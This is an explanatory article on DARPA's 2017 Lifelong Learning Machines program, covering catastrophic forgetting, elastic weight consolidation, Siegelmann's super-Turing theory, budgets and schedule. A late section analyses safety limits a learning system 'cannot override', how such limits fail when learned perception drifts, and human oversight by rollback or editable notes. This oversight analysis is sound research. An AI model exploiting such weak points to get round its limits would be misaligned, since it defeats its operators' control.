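# DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines program: origins, 2017 announcement and stated goals

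## The forgetting problem and how DARPA came to it, up to early 2017

On 16 March 2017, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced an artificial intelligence research program called Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M). The program aimed to develop systems that would keep learning after deployment without losing earlier skills, and within limits they could not override. Most machine learning systems in use at the time learned only before deployment. The main technical obstacle to continued learning was the tendency of neural networks to forget earlier skills when learning new ones, which researchers had documented in 1989.

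### How a DARPA program begins

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays outside teams to do high-risk research. Its program managers propose new programs, and about 100 of them oversee the work of thousands of researchers, according to the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021). A manager serves for two years, with a possible extension to four. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, candidates apply with a program idea that must follow the "Heilmeier Catechism", a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977. The first questions are what the applicant is trying to do, in words free of jargon, and how people do it today. According to a former manager writing in *The DARPA Model*, the head of one of DARPA's offices usually then coaches the manager, the agency's director decides whether to go ahead,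 and DARPA publishes a broad agency announcement, its formal call for proposals.

A program therefore tends to reflect the person who proposed it. Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist on leave from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, proposed L2M. She joined DARPA in July 2016, and her staff page from that autumn, DARPA's *Dr. Hava Siegelmann*, already listed "life-long learning" first among her interests. DARPA announced the program eight months after she arrived, so she very probably brought the idea with her.

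### Why engineers freeze a network before use

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. In training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its answers and uses a procedure called gradient descent to shift each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Once the error is low enough, engineers stop training and deploy the network with its weights fixed, so it keeps producing answers but no longer learns. Siegelmann told Federal News Network, after leaving DARPA, that any "experience" such a system seems to have belongs to whoever prepared its data.

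In DARPA's program announcement, *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), she said that operators have to take a system out of service and retrain it with additional data to prepare it for a new kind of situation, an approach she called "just not scalable". FedScoop's *DARPA wants to teach machines to handle new situations like 'biological systems'* reported that the call for proposals raised the same problem in military terms, because retraining takes time and money and can disrupt a mission.

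The obvious remedy, continuing to train the network by gradient descent in the field, is hard to use because it can damage skills the network already has.

### Catastrophic forgetting, with two weights

A model with two weights, both starting at zero, is enough to show the effect. It predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Task A has a single example, the input (1, 0) with the right answer 1. Task B also has one, the input (1, 1) with the right answer 0.

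The model first trains on A. Since $x_2$ is zero, $w_2$ doesn't affect the answer, so gradient descent doesn't change it and raises only $w_1$, to 1. The weights are now (1, 0) and the error on A is zero. The model then trains on B alone. Its answer is 1, which is too high, and because both inputs equal 1, gradient descent lowers both weights at the same rate until they sum to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). The model now gets B right, but its answer on A has dropped from 1 to 0.5, raising the squared error on A from 0 to 0.25.

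The weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks, giving 1 on A and 0 on B. Gradient descent didn't find them because any pair that sums to zero fits B's data equally well, and the nearest such pair to the starting point, (1, 0), is (0.5, −0.5). In a real network, the same thing happens across a vast number of weights at once and can make performance on the earlier task collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

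Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the forgetting problem in 1989. After they trained a network on sums that involve adding one, later training wiped those sums out. They then followed Barnes and Underwood's classic experiment on human memory more closely, and the network again forgot abruptly, where a gradual decline might have been expected. Roger Ratcliff found the same in 1990 across networks of several types and sizes. French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) credits these two papers with bringing the problem to the field's attention, and calls it odd that such a serious problem took more than five years to surface.

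Forgetting is simple to prevent if the old data are still available. When training alternates between A and B, the two-weight model settles at (1, −1). Large networks respond in the same way, and by 2016 researchers had used this method to train single networks to play several Atari games. But the method requires storing the old examples and replaying them during every later task, so the amount of stored data grows with the number of tasks. For a machine in the field, this amounts to the full retraining that Siegelmann wanted to eliminate.

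### The state of the art: elastic weight consolidation

In December 2016, three months before DARPA's announcement, a team mostly from the AI company DeepMind published a method that did not need the old data (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*). They based it on findings from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow, and the enlarged connections persist for months while the mouse learns other things. If experimenters erase them, the mouse loses the skill. The team's method, elastic weight consolidation, imitates this by slowing changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks and leaving the rest free to change.

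While the network learns task B, training minimises the error on B plus a penalty for moving away from the weights that task A left behind:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1(w_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2(w_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\right]$$

The bracket holds one term for each weight. $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $a_i$ is its value at the end of training on A. $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. $F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$ for task A, which the method takes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Roughly, $F_i$ is large if a small change in that weight would make performance on A much worse. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer where $F_i$ is larger.

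In the two-weight model, A's answer depends only on $w_1$, so (with the usual assumptions about noise) $F_1 = 1$ and $F_2 = 0$. Training on B then minimises $(w_1 + w_2)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2$. For any positive $\lambda$, both terms are zero only at (1, −1). The second term holds $w_1$ at 1, and training fits B by adjusting $w_2$, which doesn't affect A's answer.

The method needs the importance values to work. If both weights have equally stiff springs, with $\lambda = 4$, training settles at (0.75, −0.25), where the squared error is about 0.06 on A and 0.25 on B. The model forgets some of A and still fails to learn B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw this pattern in a real network. They made a series of tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels of every image in a fixed random way, with a new scramble for each task. With plain gradient descent,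 the network forgot the old scrambles. Equal springs protected the first task but kept the network from learning the second. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in error, whereas earlier methods had managed about two.

The harder test used Atari games. For each run, the team chose ten games from 19 that a standard game-playing network could master individually, and had a single agent play them in random order, returning to each several times. The agent could score up to 1 point per game, with 1 meaning human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. With plain gradient descent, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned several, but its total was lower than ten separate networks would have scored.

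Kirkpatrick and colleagues also investigated the cause of that shortfall. They trained an agent on one game and added noise only to combinations of weights that were irrelevant according to the importance values. This did as much damage as noise spread according to the importance values, when it should have done none. The method had underestimated how much certain weights mattered. (The two-weight model does not show this flaw because $w_2$ really is irrelevant to A.) Besides the penalty, the agent relied on a separate short-term store of recent play for each game, a small number of weights reserved for each game, and a component that identified the current game.

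That was about as far as the field had got when DARPA announced L2M. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) have since replicated the core result in a paper with the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They again found much less forgetting on scrambled and rotated digits, though the networks learned new tasks slightly more slowly. But the Atari agents protected what they had learned about a game only after 20 million frames of play, and they played the same ten games repeatedly. DARPA's example was a driverless car that learns from accidents and blind spots on the road, where a situation may come up only once.

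### Siegelmann's theory and her interest in biology

Siegelmann came to lifelong learning from the theory of computation. The field's standard model is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It runs a fixed program that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. As a doctoral student at Rutgers University in the early 1990s, Siegelmann treated a neural network as a computer, with no tape or separate program, and asked what it could compute. In *Turing on Super-Turing and Adaptivity*, Siegelmann (2013) recalled trying to prove that such a network could do no more than a Turing machine, and being surprised to prove that it could do more.

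Siegelmann and her adviser, Eduardo Sontag, showed that the power of a network with loops depends on what kind of numbers its weights are. If they are ordinary fractions, the network has exactly the power of a Turing machine. If they can be any real number, it can do more, and Siegelmann called this level "super-Turing". The extra power comes from the weights' digits. Turing had shown that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But if all programs were put in a numbered list, there would be a weight whose $n$th digit is 1 if program $n$ stops and 0 if it does not, and a network with that weight could look up the answer. Critics have stressed that nobody could ever work out this weight.

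Siegelmann later replaced the exotic numbers with weights that change while the network runs. Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014), in *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that such a network can reach the super-Turing level even when its weights are ordinary fractions that switch between just two values. This tied the theory to learning, and Siegelmann concluded more broadly that a Turing machine can only do what somebody programmed, while living things adapt. In *Scientists to Make Computer With Human-like Learning Skill*, Tom's Hardware quoted her comparing the Turing machine to a train on a fixed track and the super-Turing machine to an airplane.

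Biology had informed Siegelmann's work well before L2M. In a 2003 paper she noted how hard it is to build artificial systems that adapt or switch between modes of operation as the brain does. Her 2013 paper drew on bacteria that reshape their colonies under threat, and on the finding that a memory becomes open to change each time an animal recalls it. L2M drew on both this biology and the idea of super-Turing computation. DARPA traced one of the program's two technical areas to her "longstanding interest in biological learning mechanisms", and in her slides for a DARPA meeting in July 2018, *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, she still presented lifelong learning as a step from Turing to super-Turing machines.

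### The "hardware side"

DARPA's spokesman, Jared Adams, gave a different account of L2M's origins. He told FedScoop that the program "fits into the hardware side" of the agency's work on AI because it sought new circuit designs that could support learning on the fly. It followed earlier DARPA-funded work on circuitry modelled on structures in biological systems, "such as neural networks and cortical layers". Adams also saw a thematic link with the Cyber Grand Challenge, a DARPA contest for computers that find and patch security flaws without human help.

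Adams did not name the earlier circuit work in the remarks FedScoop printed, but a program called Cortical Processor fits the description well. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) describes algorithms inspired by biology, research into silicon circuits to run them, and sensor systems that could adapt to new kinds of data without laborious reprogramming. The entry shows $6.0 million for fiscal year 2017 and nothing afterwards, so the money stopped just as L2M was starting. The connection to Adams's remarks is an inference from the match in subject and timing, since the budget entry does not mention L2M.

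Adams's label, the "hardware side", seems to describe which office owned the program more than what most of its researchers did. Siegelmann told Federal News Network that L2M came out of DARPA's hardware office, the Microsystems Technology Office, where she first worked, but that the program was mainly about software. She expected to need hardware next, and DARPA issued a separate request for information on it later in 2017.

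### Did learning in use need "a new computing paradigm"?

Siegelmann included her theory in the announcement. She said that today's computers run "prewritten programs incapable of adapting as they execute", that this model has not changed since Turing, and that L2M "calls for a new computing paradigm".

This is wrong as a description of computers. An ordinary computer holds its programs and data in the same kind of memory and can rewrite either. A learning algorithm is an ordinary program that changes the numbers governing later behaviour, and if engineers leave it running after deployment, the system updates itself. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agents kept learning from game to game without any new kind of computer. Turing saw no conflict between computing and learning either. The last part of his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, is about learning machines and proposes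 a "child machine", which lecture slides by the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton summarise as a simple program that learns from reward and punishment.

Siegelmann had answered this objection in 2013. She argued that a machine that updates itself by prewritten rules is still pre-programmed, whereas an animal acquires behaviour that nobody wrote. At any given moment a learning system is equivalent to some Turing machine, but the environment keeps changing which one, so no single Turing machine is equivalent to it over its whole life.

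Her own theorem undercuts the argument, at least for anything DARPA could build. Cabessa and Siegelmann state that changing the weights of a network that uses ordinary fractions takes it beyond Turing's limit only if no Turing machine could compute the pattern of changes. Gradient descent and elastic weight consolidation are both computable, as is any other learning rule that an engineer can write as a program. They suggest that the uncomputable part could come from outside, from nature or from quantum randomness. That may be so, but an ordinary computer with a sensor would receive the same signals, and a fixed program could store them and act on them. Even a tiny random disturbance in the neurons' values also reduces the networks in the theorem to the level of the simplest automata, below the Turing machine. Siegelmann's answer was to use digital neurons of fixed precision and let the network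 grow, which seems much like a conventional computer with room for more memory.

She gave a better, practical reply in the radio interview. AI chips multiply large tables of numbers very fast, which suits a finished network, but lifelong learning needs hardware that can support changes. With elastic weight consolidation, for example, the system has to store three numbers for each weight (its current value, old value and importance), where a frozen network needs only one, and it has to be able to rewrite them during use. Testing would also have to change, because a check made before deployment doesn't cover how the system changes afterwards.

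The claim stands up much better if the "paradigm" is the routine of training a network, freezing it and deploying it. Computers could always alter their own programs, but in early 2017 researchers had no general method for making a network's alterations improve it without erasing what it already knew. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2024 review, still found that deep networks "almost completely lack this ability". The case for L2M rested on that gap and would have been just as strong without any theorem about super-Turing machines.

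## What DARPA asked for in March and April 2017

DARPA described L2M to the public in its March announcement and to potential bidders in its April broad agency announcement. In both, it asked for systems that keep learning while they work. In March it also stressed control over such systems but did not mention forgetting, which Siegelmann was soon discussing in public.

### Unfamiliar situations

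The March announcement opens with self-driving taxis, phones that respond to speech, and computers that beat champions at chess and Go. The Defense Department was already using AI in cybersecurity and logistics planning. DARPA complained that all these systems could handle only situations people had prepared them for. Otherwise, DARPA wrote, they are "stymied, unable to determine what to do", whereas human drivers get better at handling unfamiliar situations.

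This is too strong as a description of neural networks. A trained network gives sensible answers to many inputs it has never seen, and when it fails, it usually still produces an output. After training on task A alone, the two-weight model has weights (1, 0). Given task B's input, (1, 1), which is new to it, the model returns 1, as it does for A, and nothing in the output marks the input as unfamiliar. A machine that learns in the field therefore needs a way to detect that something is new, as well as a way to learn from it. Siegelmann covered this in the July 2018 slides, which list "knowing when to learn" as part of one of the program's core capabilities.

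In DARPA's main example, a driverless car would apply what it had learned on the road to circumstances that nobody had programmed it for. According to the picture's caption, the car's learning system would use sensor data both to drive and "to modify its own programming and database".

The hard part is working out what to change, because an accident doesn't show which earlier decision caused it or what the car should have done instead. In ordinary training, engineers supply the right answers, but DARPA didn't explain in March where a car on the road would get them. By 2018 this problem was one of the program's research topics. In her slides, Siegelmann calls for theory that combines learning from labelled examples, from unlabelled data and from rewards. She also describes a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in which an agent would use its idle time to set itself substitute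 tasks, so that it could learn without labels.

DARPA acknowledged that the basic understanding of how a machine could draw general lessons from specific situations was "still immature". Its technical goal was for systems to learn from new situations and become "better and more reliable", while staying "within a predetermined set of limits that the system cannot override".

### Building the systems

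DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. One was for building systems that learn in use, and it covered network theory, algorithms, software and computer architectures. Teams in this area had to show a working system, and FedScoop reported that they could do this in software alone or with a physical machine.

A team can reset a simulation and run it thousands of times, which makes it easy to check whether a system still performs its old tasks. A robot or a car gets far fewer tries and may meet a dangerous situation only once, so it is a better test of whether the system can learn from rare events. Since DARPA accepted either simulated or physical demonstrations, a team could meet this requirement without testing its system under the conditions in the driverless-car example.

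In the same area, DARPA also wanted techniques for monitoring a system's behaviour, limiting how far it could adapt, and intervening in its functions when necessary. Developing these controls alongside the learning methods makes good technical sense, because what an operator can monitor depends on how the system stores what it learns. The drawback is that each team probably had to split its time between the controls and the learning itself.

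### Learning from living things

In the other technical area, researchers would study how living systems learn and adapt, and then consider "whether and how" machine learning could use the same principles. The "whether" matters because a mechanism may work in an animal for reasons that don't carry over to a computer.

According to FedScoop, DARPA's call for proposals described ideas from biology as one of the project's "supporting pillars" and extended the search beyond the human brain to "lower animal brains, and even organisms without brains". DARPA included these because they are less complex but still behave in remarkable ways. A simple organism should make it easier to trace a behaviour to its cause. Siegelmann had already drawn on bacterial colonies in 2013. A Tufts University project in the 2018 slides explored learning without a brain. It studied electrical signalling in the body's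 ordinary cells as a model for robots that recover from injury and adapt to new surroundings.

Elastic weight consolidation, which drew on studies of mice, was already an example of successful translation from biology to software, because Kirkpatrick and colleagues could measure how much it reduced forgetting. DARPA planned to ask for the same kind of evidence. In its May 2017 budget text, it scheduled a description of how a new biological mechanism "will be proven and measured in software", along with preliminary specifications of the test data.

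DARPA expected teams to combine biology and neuroscience with mathematics, computer science and engineering. In March, it had presented the program as a chance to build a community of computer scientists and biologists.

### What the call for proposals added

No copy of the full call, numbered HR001117S0016, has turned up, so this account relies on quotations in the press and summaries by research organisations. *DARPA Broad Agency Announcement* (Wright, 2017), a post on the Computing Community Consortium's blog, gives what appears to be DARPA's own summary. According to this summary, DARPA wanted machine learning that lets systems "learn continually as they operate and apply previous knowledge to novel situations". The summary also claims, without qualification, that current AI systems cannot learn from data during execution. That was true of most deployed products but not of AI in general,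 since the Atari agents of December 2016 learned as they played.

The call was more specific about military uses than the March announcement. FedScoop's report names supply chains, logistics and visual recognition as areas where the details "aren't defined in advance". Defense One's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence That Doesn't Forget Everything It Knows* (2017) quotes the call as saying that existing technology is restricted to situations with "narrowly predefined rule sets". For example, a supply-planning system might have to cope with the loss of a port, or a recognition system might encounter a vehicle that was missing from its training images.

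DARPA also wanted systems that could handle a change of mission. When commanders change the mission, a planning system gets a new job, and its old measure of success may no longer apply, whereas a port closure leaves it with the same job under new conditions.

DARPA excluded "research that results in incremental improvements to the existing state of practice", a condition it attaches to many of its programs. This favoured new mechanisms over improvements to the best existing one, elastic weight consolidation, which was then four months old. A proposal to estimate that method's importance values slightly more accurately would presumably have been excluded, even though Kirkpatrick and colleagues had identified those estimates as a weak point.

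The summaries do not give the criteria for judging proposals or the results DARPA required at each stage. *U.S. DOD/DARPA*, a notice from the Technion, an Israeli university, says DARPA strongly encouraged bidders to send an abstract first, to save both sides unnecessary work. It also describes a four-year program "divided into two", which probably means two phases. A contract notice reprinted by Loren Data's SAM Daily in February 2018 shows that the research institute SRI International had a contract for Phase 1, with Phase 2 as an option. DARPA could therefore decide after the first phase whether to keep paying for the work.

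### Research aims in the budget text

The budget text of May 2017 is short, but it breaks "lifelong learning" into separate abilities more clearly than the March announcement does. DARPA wanted network structures that

- improve their performance by processing new data from the field,
- learn new tasks "without forgetting previous tasks", and
- use context to understand their surroundings.

Without context, some sequences of tasks are impossible to learn. Suppose that two tasks present the same input, 1, but the right answer is 1 in the first task and 0 in the second. A model that sees only this input must give the same answer both times, so it will get one wrong. A second input can signal the task, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The examples then become (1, 0) with the answer 1 and (1, 1) with the answer 0. These are tasks A and B of the two-weight model, and the weights (1,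 −1) solve both. The Atari agents similarly needed a component that identified the current game.

For fiscal year 2018, DARPA planned to define the components of a lifelong learning system, draft a description of applications that would use them, describe how to prove and measure a biological mechanism, and run a first evaluation of the software on a test dataset. All of this is software work, and DARPA budgeted for L2M under "Math and Computer Sciences", although the same document has a separate project for electronics. This supports Siegelmann's account of L2M as mainly a software program over the spokesman's mention of a "hardware side". DARPA also classed the work as basic research, which fits the modest plans for the first year better than it fits the driverless car.

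### The wording on forgetting

In March, DARPA complained about having to retrain systems but didn't mention forgetting. The omission makes some sense, because full retraining, with the old data included, doesn't cause forgetting. Defense One reported that Siegelmann connected the two problems at a panel that spring, where she described "catastrophic forgetting" as a possible result of retraining a system on new data.

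None of the published quotations from the call for proposals contain the term, so it is uncertain whether the call uses it. DARPA may at least have stated the aim. *DARPA solicits information for new lifelong machine learning program* (Mishory, 2017) quotes the call as seeking systems that "learn continuously during execution and", where the quotation breaks off. In a statement that DARPA (2019) published two years later, Siegelmann used the same four words to describe the program's "prime objective", and her sentence ends "without forgetting previous learning". The call may have contained an early version of the whole sentence, but she could equally have added the ending later.

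From May 2017 on, the aim appears regularly, including in the budget text and in DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018). The program's later web page, DARPA's *L2M*, repeats the 2019 objective almost word for word.

| Document | On forgetting | On limits |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, announcement, March 2017 | Nothing | Limits the system "cannot override"; monitoring and intervention |
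| DARPA, budget text, May 2017 | "without forgetting previous tasks" | Nothing |
| Siegelmann, slides, July 2018 | "without forgetting previously learned tasks"; names catastrophic forgetting | "Safety and monitoring" |
| DARPA, statement, 2019 | "without forgetting previous learning" | "subject to safety limits" |
| DARPA, later program page | "without forgetting previous learning" | "subject to safety limits"; "innate system limits" |

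The change from "tasks" to "learning" makes the aim broader and harder to test. Researchers can list a system's earlier tasks and rerun each one. "Previous learning" would also include, for example, how a car once handled a flooded underpass, a situation that might never appear in a test of ordinary driving.

A network of fixed size also can't be guaranteed to learn "without forgetting", if the phrase is taken literally. Add a task C to the two-weight model, with the input (0, 1) and the right answer 0. Task A requires $w_1 = 1$ and task C requires $w_2 = 0$, but task B requires the two weights to sum to zero, so no pair of weights solves all three. If each task counts equally, the best compromise is (2/3, −1/3), which leaves a squared error of 1/9 on every task. The model has to either grow or lose accuracy on at least one task. Siegelmann's slides allow for this. They contrast today's "rigid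 model" with a flexible one, and they include the phrase "balancing stability vs. plasticity", which implies a trade-off. Some forgetting is also desirable, for example when a road layout changes and the car's old knowledge of it is wrong.

### Limits that the system "cannot override"

In the call for proposals, DARPA argued that a system that can learn in use "is safer" because it can adapt to unforeseen circumstances. But such a system could also learn something harmful, and the limits in the March announcement address that danger. DARPA did not define those limits.

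The most direct reading of "setting limits on the scope of its ability to adapt" is a cap on how far the weights can move. If engineers forbid either weight in the two-weight model from moving more than 0.25 from its value after task A, training on B stops at (0.75, −0.25). The answer on A falls only from 1 to 0.75, but the answer on B is 0.5 when it should be 0. The cap prevents the learning it was meant to make safe, because the weights that solve both tasks, (1, −1), are out of reach. In this small model, the cap does guarantee that no answer changes by more than 0.5 if the inputs lie between 0 and 1. In a deep network, however, changes in one layer feed into the next, and small shifts in many weights can add up to a large change in what the system does.

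Engineers could instead leave learning unrestricted and put a fixed check on the system's actions. They would store the check in memory that the learning procedure can't write to, which would give "cannot override" a literal meaning. Siegelmann may have had something like this in mind in 2018, when the slides called for hardware that "supports updates, protects manipulations", though they don't explain the phrase.

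For a driverless car, such a check might allow only speeds at which the car can stop before the nearest obstacle:

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act, $b$ the rate of braking and $d$ the distance to the obstacle. With a delay of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the check limits the speed to 18 metres per second, or about 65 km/h, when an obstacle is 36 metres away, regardless of what the system has learned.

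But the check works only if the numbers it receives are accurate. If the car's vision system, which is also learning, comes to judge that obstacle to be 60 metres away when it is closer, the check will allow 24 metres per second. The car needs 60 metres to stop at that speed, so it hits the obstacle without having overridden anything.

The braking figure is also a problem, because it might fall to 2 on snow, and a car travelling at 18 metres per second would then need 90 metres to stop. Engineers could assume snow at all times, but this would limit the car to about 40 km/h on a dry road with the same view ahead. Or they could let the car learn how well it brakes in each set of conditions, much like the car in Siegelmann's slides that improves every time it drives on snow. Part of the limit would then no longer be predetermined.

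Siegelmann argued for the program on the grounds that programmers can't anticipate every surprising situation, but limits set in advance have to work in those same situations. This is the main difficulty with DARPA's goal. The best answer is that setting limits takes less foresight than specifying behaviour. An engineer who has no idea how a car should handle a landslide can still rule out driving into people. That is partly right, but to enforce a limit on outcomes, the machine must predict what its actions will lead to. A top speed is easy to enforce but only loosely related to harm. The more closely a limit tracks what people care about, the more enforcing it seems to depend on the system's own learned model of the world.

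The other safeguard DARPA named is human intervention, which requires less foresight. Operators could test each update before it takes effect, or save copies of the weights and restore an earlier one when something goes wrong. However, restoring last month's copy removes everything the system has learned since then, good or bad. A more recent forum post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, recommends a design that partly avoids this problem, modeled on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Future agents would store what they learn as plain-language notes that people could read and edit. An operator could then delete one bad lesson and keep the rest, which is very hard to do when the lessons are spread across a network's weights.

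DARPA also didn't specify who could change the limits. If a system has to adapt when commanders change its mission, some of its limits may have to change too, so safety depends partly on who has the authority to change them. DARPA didn't specify what a system should do when it reaches a limit either, and an aircraft can't slow down and stop as a car usually can.

DARPA could be more exact about limits when the technology allowed it. The same budget document describes BRASS, a program on software that adapts to changes in its computing resources. In BRASS, adaptation relies on "rigorously defined specifications", and DARPA planned tools to verify changes while the software runs and to preserve "important system invariants", properties that must stay true throughout. L2M's entry includes nothing similar, and none of its four plans for 2018 involves testing a limit. One likely reason is that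 engineers can write down what conventional software must do, but nobody has a complete specification for recognising a vehicle or driving through snow.

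## Timetable, money and early press coverage

DARPA planned to have researchers working on L2M within eight months of announcing it. The only contract signing date found is almost three months after that target.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2017 | DARPA announces the program |
| 30 March 2017 | Proposers Day, a meeting for potential bidders |
| 12 April 2017 | Call for proposals |
| 3 May 2017 | Abstracts due |
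| 21 June 2017 | Full proposals due |
| 1 November 2017 | Estimated start of the four-year program |
| 30 November 2017 | Request for information on hardware |
| 29 January 2018 | Contract with SRI International |

### The schedule for bidders

DARPA held a Proposers Day 13 days before it issued the call, to explain the program and let researchers look for partners. The early date probably helped, because DARPA wanted biologists and computer scientists to bid together, and many of them would not have known each other. After the call came out, teams had three weeks to submit an abstract and ten weeks to submit a full proposal.

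Academics who didn't follow government procurement notices could easily lose much of that time. On 8 May, the Computing Community Consortium (2017) wrote on its blog that DARPA had "just released" the call, but DARPA had released it 26 days earlier, and the deadline for abstracts had passed five days before the post. Researchers who first heard of L2M there could still bid, because DARPA encouraged abstracts but didn't require them. However, they had about six weeks to form a team and write a proposal, and they had missed the chance to try out their idea on DARPA first.

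DARPA then allowed 19 weeks to judge the proposals and sign contracts. According to FedScoop, the agency expected to make several awards and estimated that work would start on 1 November. The award notice in SAM Daily dates SRI's contract to 29 January 2018, 89 days after the estimated start.

One contract is not enough evidence that the whole program was late. No other L2M award notice has turned up, and some teams may have started on time. DARPA often has military laboratories sign and manage its contracts, which may be why the notices are hard to find.

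DARPA's budget documents suggest that at least one part of the work slipped by a year. In February 2018, DARPA planned to spend part of fiscal year 2018 working out how to prove and measure new biological mechanisms in software. In March 2019, it listed the same task, in the same words, among its plans for fiscal year 2019.

Congress may have contributed to the delay. Fiscal year 2018 began on 1 October 2017, but Congress didn't pass a full-year budget until March 2018. Until then, the government ran on stopgap funding, which usually comes with restrictions on new projects. DARPA still signed its contract with SRI during this period, but the restrictions could have slowed other contracts.

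Four years from its estimated start, L2M would have ended at the end of October 2021. Siegelmann would have to leave by July 2020 under DARPA's four-year limit for managers, so a change of manager was almost certain from the beginning. DARPA's *Lifelong Learning Machines Workshop* (2021), an information sheet for a meeting on 20 October 2021, names Ted Senator as program manager and describes L2M as "now in Phase 2", the phase for developing practical systems. The program then had 11 days left on its original schedule. This timing is consistent with either a start a few months late or an extension by DARPA.

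### The request for information on hardware

DARPA issued a separate notice about hardware, *Computing Hardware for Lifelong Learning Request for Information (RFI)* (2017), four weeks after the estimated start. The notice, numbered DARPA-SN-18-08, named Siegelmann as the contact. An agency uses a request for information to find out what companies and laboratories could build. The request doesn't lead directly to a contract, but the agency may then issue a call for proposals. DARPA scheduled the notice to be archived on 6 January 2018, so respondents probably had five weeks at most.

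Asking for information was a sensible first step, because different ways of preventing forgetting need different hardware. A frozen network with 10 million four-byte weights needs 40 megabytes of memory. Elastic weight consolidation stores three numbers per weight, which raises this to 120 megabytes. The chip has to read all three numbers every time it updates a weight, so a designer would want to put that memory close to the processor.

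A system that replays old examples would need a large store that it can read quickly. For example, 100,000 uncompressed colour images of 256 by 256 pixels take up about 20 gigabytes, far more than the network itself. A network that grows as it learns would need spare capacity that sits idle at first. A chip built for one of these methods could be a poor fit for another, and in November 2017 DARPA didn't yet know which would work best.

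The request also gives context for the spokesman's remark about the "hardware side", because at the end of November DARPA was still finding out what hardware for lifelong learning might look like.

### Annual budgets

Each year DARPA sends Congress a budget document covering the previous fiscal year, the current one and the one for which it is requesting money. The figure for a given year can therefore change from one document to the next, as it did for L2M.

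| Fiscal year | Document of May 2017 | Document of February 2018 | Document of March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Nothing | Nothing | Not covered |
| 2018 | $16.1 million requested | $16.1 million, unchanged | $19.0 million reported |
| 2019 | No L2M figure | $16.1 million requested | $16.1 million for the current year |
| 2020 | Not covered | No L2M figure | $16.2 million requested |

In May 2017, DARPA requested $16.1 million for L2M for fiscal year 2018 and listed no funding for it in the previous two years. L2M was therefore a new item, and probably one of the "pair of novel machine-learning efforts" that Inside Defense, a defense news service, noticed in the request. Inside Defense put DARPA's whole request at $3.1 billion, of which L2M was about half a percent.

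That was an ordinary amount for a DARPA program in this field. BRASS, the program on adaptive software, was due to receive $17.5 million in the same year, and World Modelers, which built models of problems such as food shortages, was due to receive $16.8 million. But L2M reached this size in its first year. World Modelers had started with $10.9 million the year before, and DARPA later requested $6.2 million for the first year of Machine Common Sense, a program on everyday reasoning by computers.

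The $16.1 million was a request for one year, so it far understates L2M's total cost. DARPA later reported $19.0 million for fiscal year 2018 alone, 18% more than it had requested, and did not explain the increase. L2M's funding rose even though DARPA's basic research budget for that year ended up $28.9 million below the request. About half of that shortfall was a general cut by Congress, and most of the rest went to research by small businesses. Some programs in the same part of the budget shrank. Synergistic Discovery and Design, which used data to speed up scientific research, fell from a planned $21.0 million to $19.0 million. DARPA seems to have given L2M some priority in dividing the smaller budget.

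### The move to the electronics budget

In fiscal year 2019, DARPA moved L2M from "Math and Computer Sciences", the part of the budget where it began, to a new project called "Beyond Scaling Sciences", with another $16.1 million. L2M's funding under "Math and Computer Sciences" therefore drops from $19.0 million to nothing that year, which could easily be mistaken for a cancellation.

The new project, Beyond Scaling Sciences, was to look for new materials, devices and circuit designs that could improve chips. For decades, chips had improved as manufacturers made transistors smaller, but DARPA expected this to reach physical limits within ten years. The project was part of DARPA's Electronics Resurgence Initiative. L2M made up 29% of the project's first budget request and was the only one of its four programs to come from the mathematics and computing budget.

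Yet none of L2M's plans for fiscal year 2019 mentions a circuit. DARPA wanted to

- show that systems could improve while operating,
- design algorithms that apply earlier information to new situations,
- find a method that balances learning with "keeping some previous knowledge", and
- give the teams common test data.

The transfer probably happened because DARPA's hardware office ran the program. The budget heading is therefore a weak guide to what the researchers were doing.

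The third plan is also more modest than the program description printed just above it, in which DARPA wanted networks to learn new tasks "without forgetting previous tasks". A network of fixed size can meet the goal of keeping *some* knowledge. DARPA became more confident, however, about L2M's military uses. In May 2017 it wrote that the program's capabilities "could impact" many military applications, and in February 2018 it changed this to "would impact". SRI's contract was only days or weeks old then, so research results are unlikely to have prompted the change.

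Funding for Beyond Scaling Sciences then fell from the $55.1 million requested for 2019 to $51.1 million. The whole cut came from its programs on materials and circuit design, and L2M kept its $16.1 million. For fiscal year 2020, DARPA requested $16.2 million for L2M and attributed the small increase to "minor program repricing".

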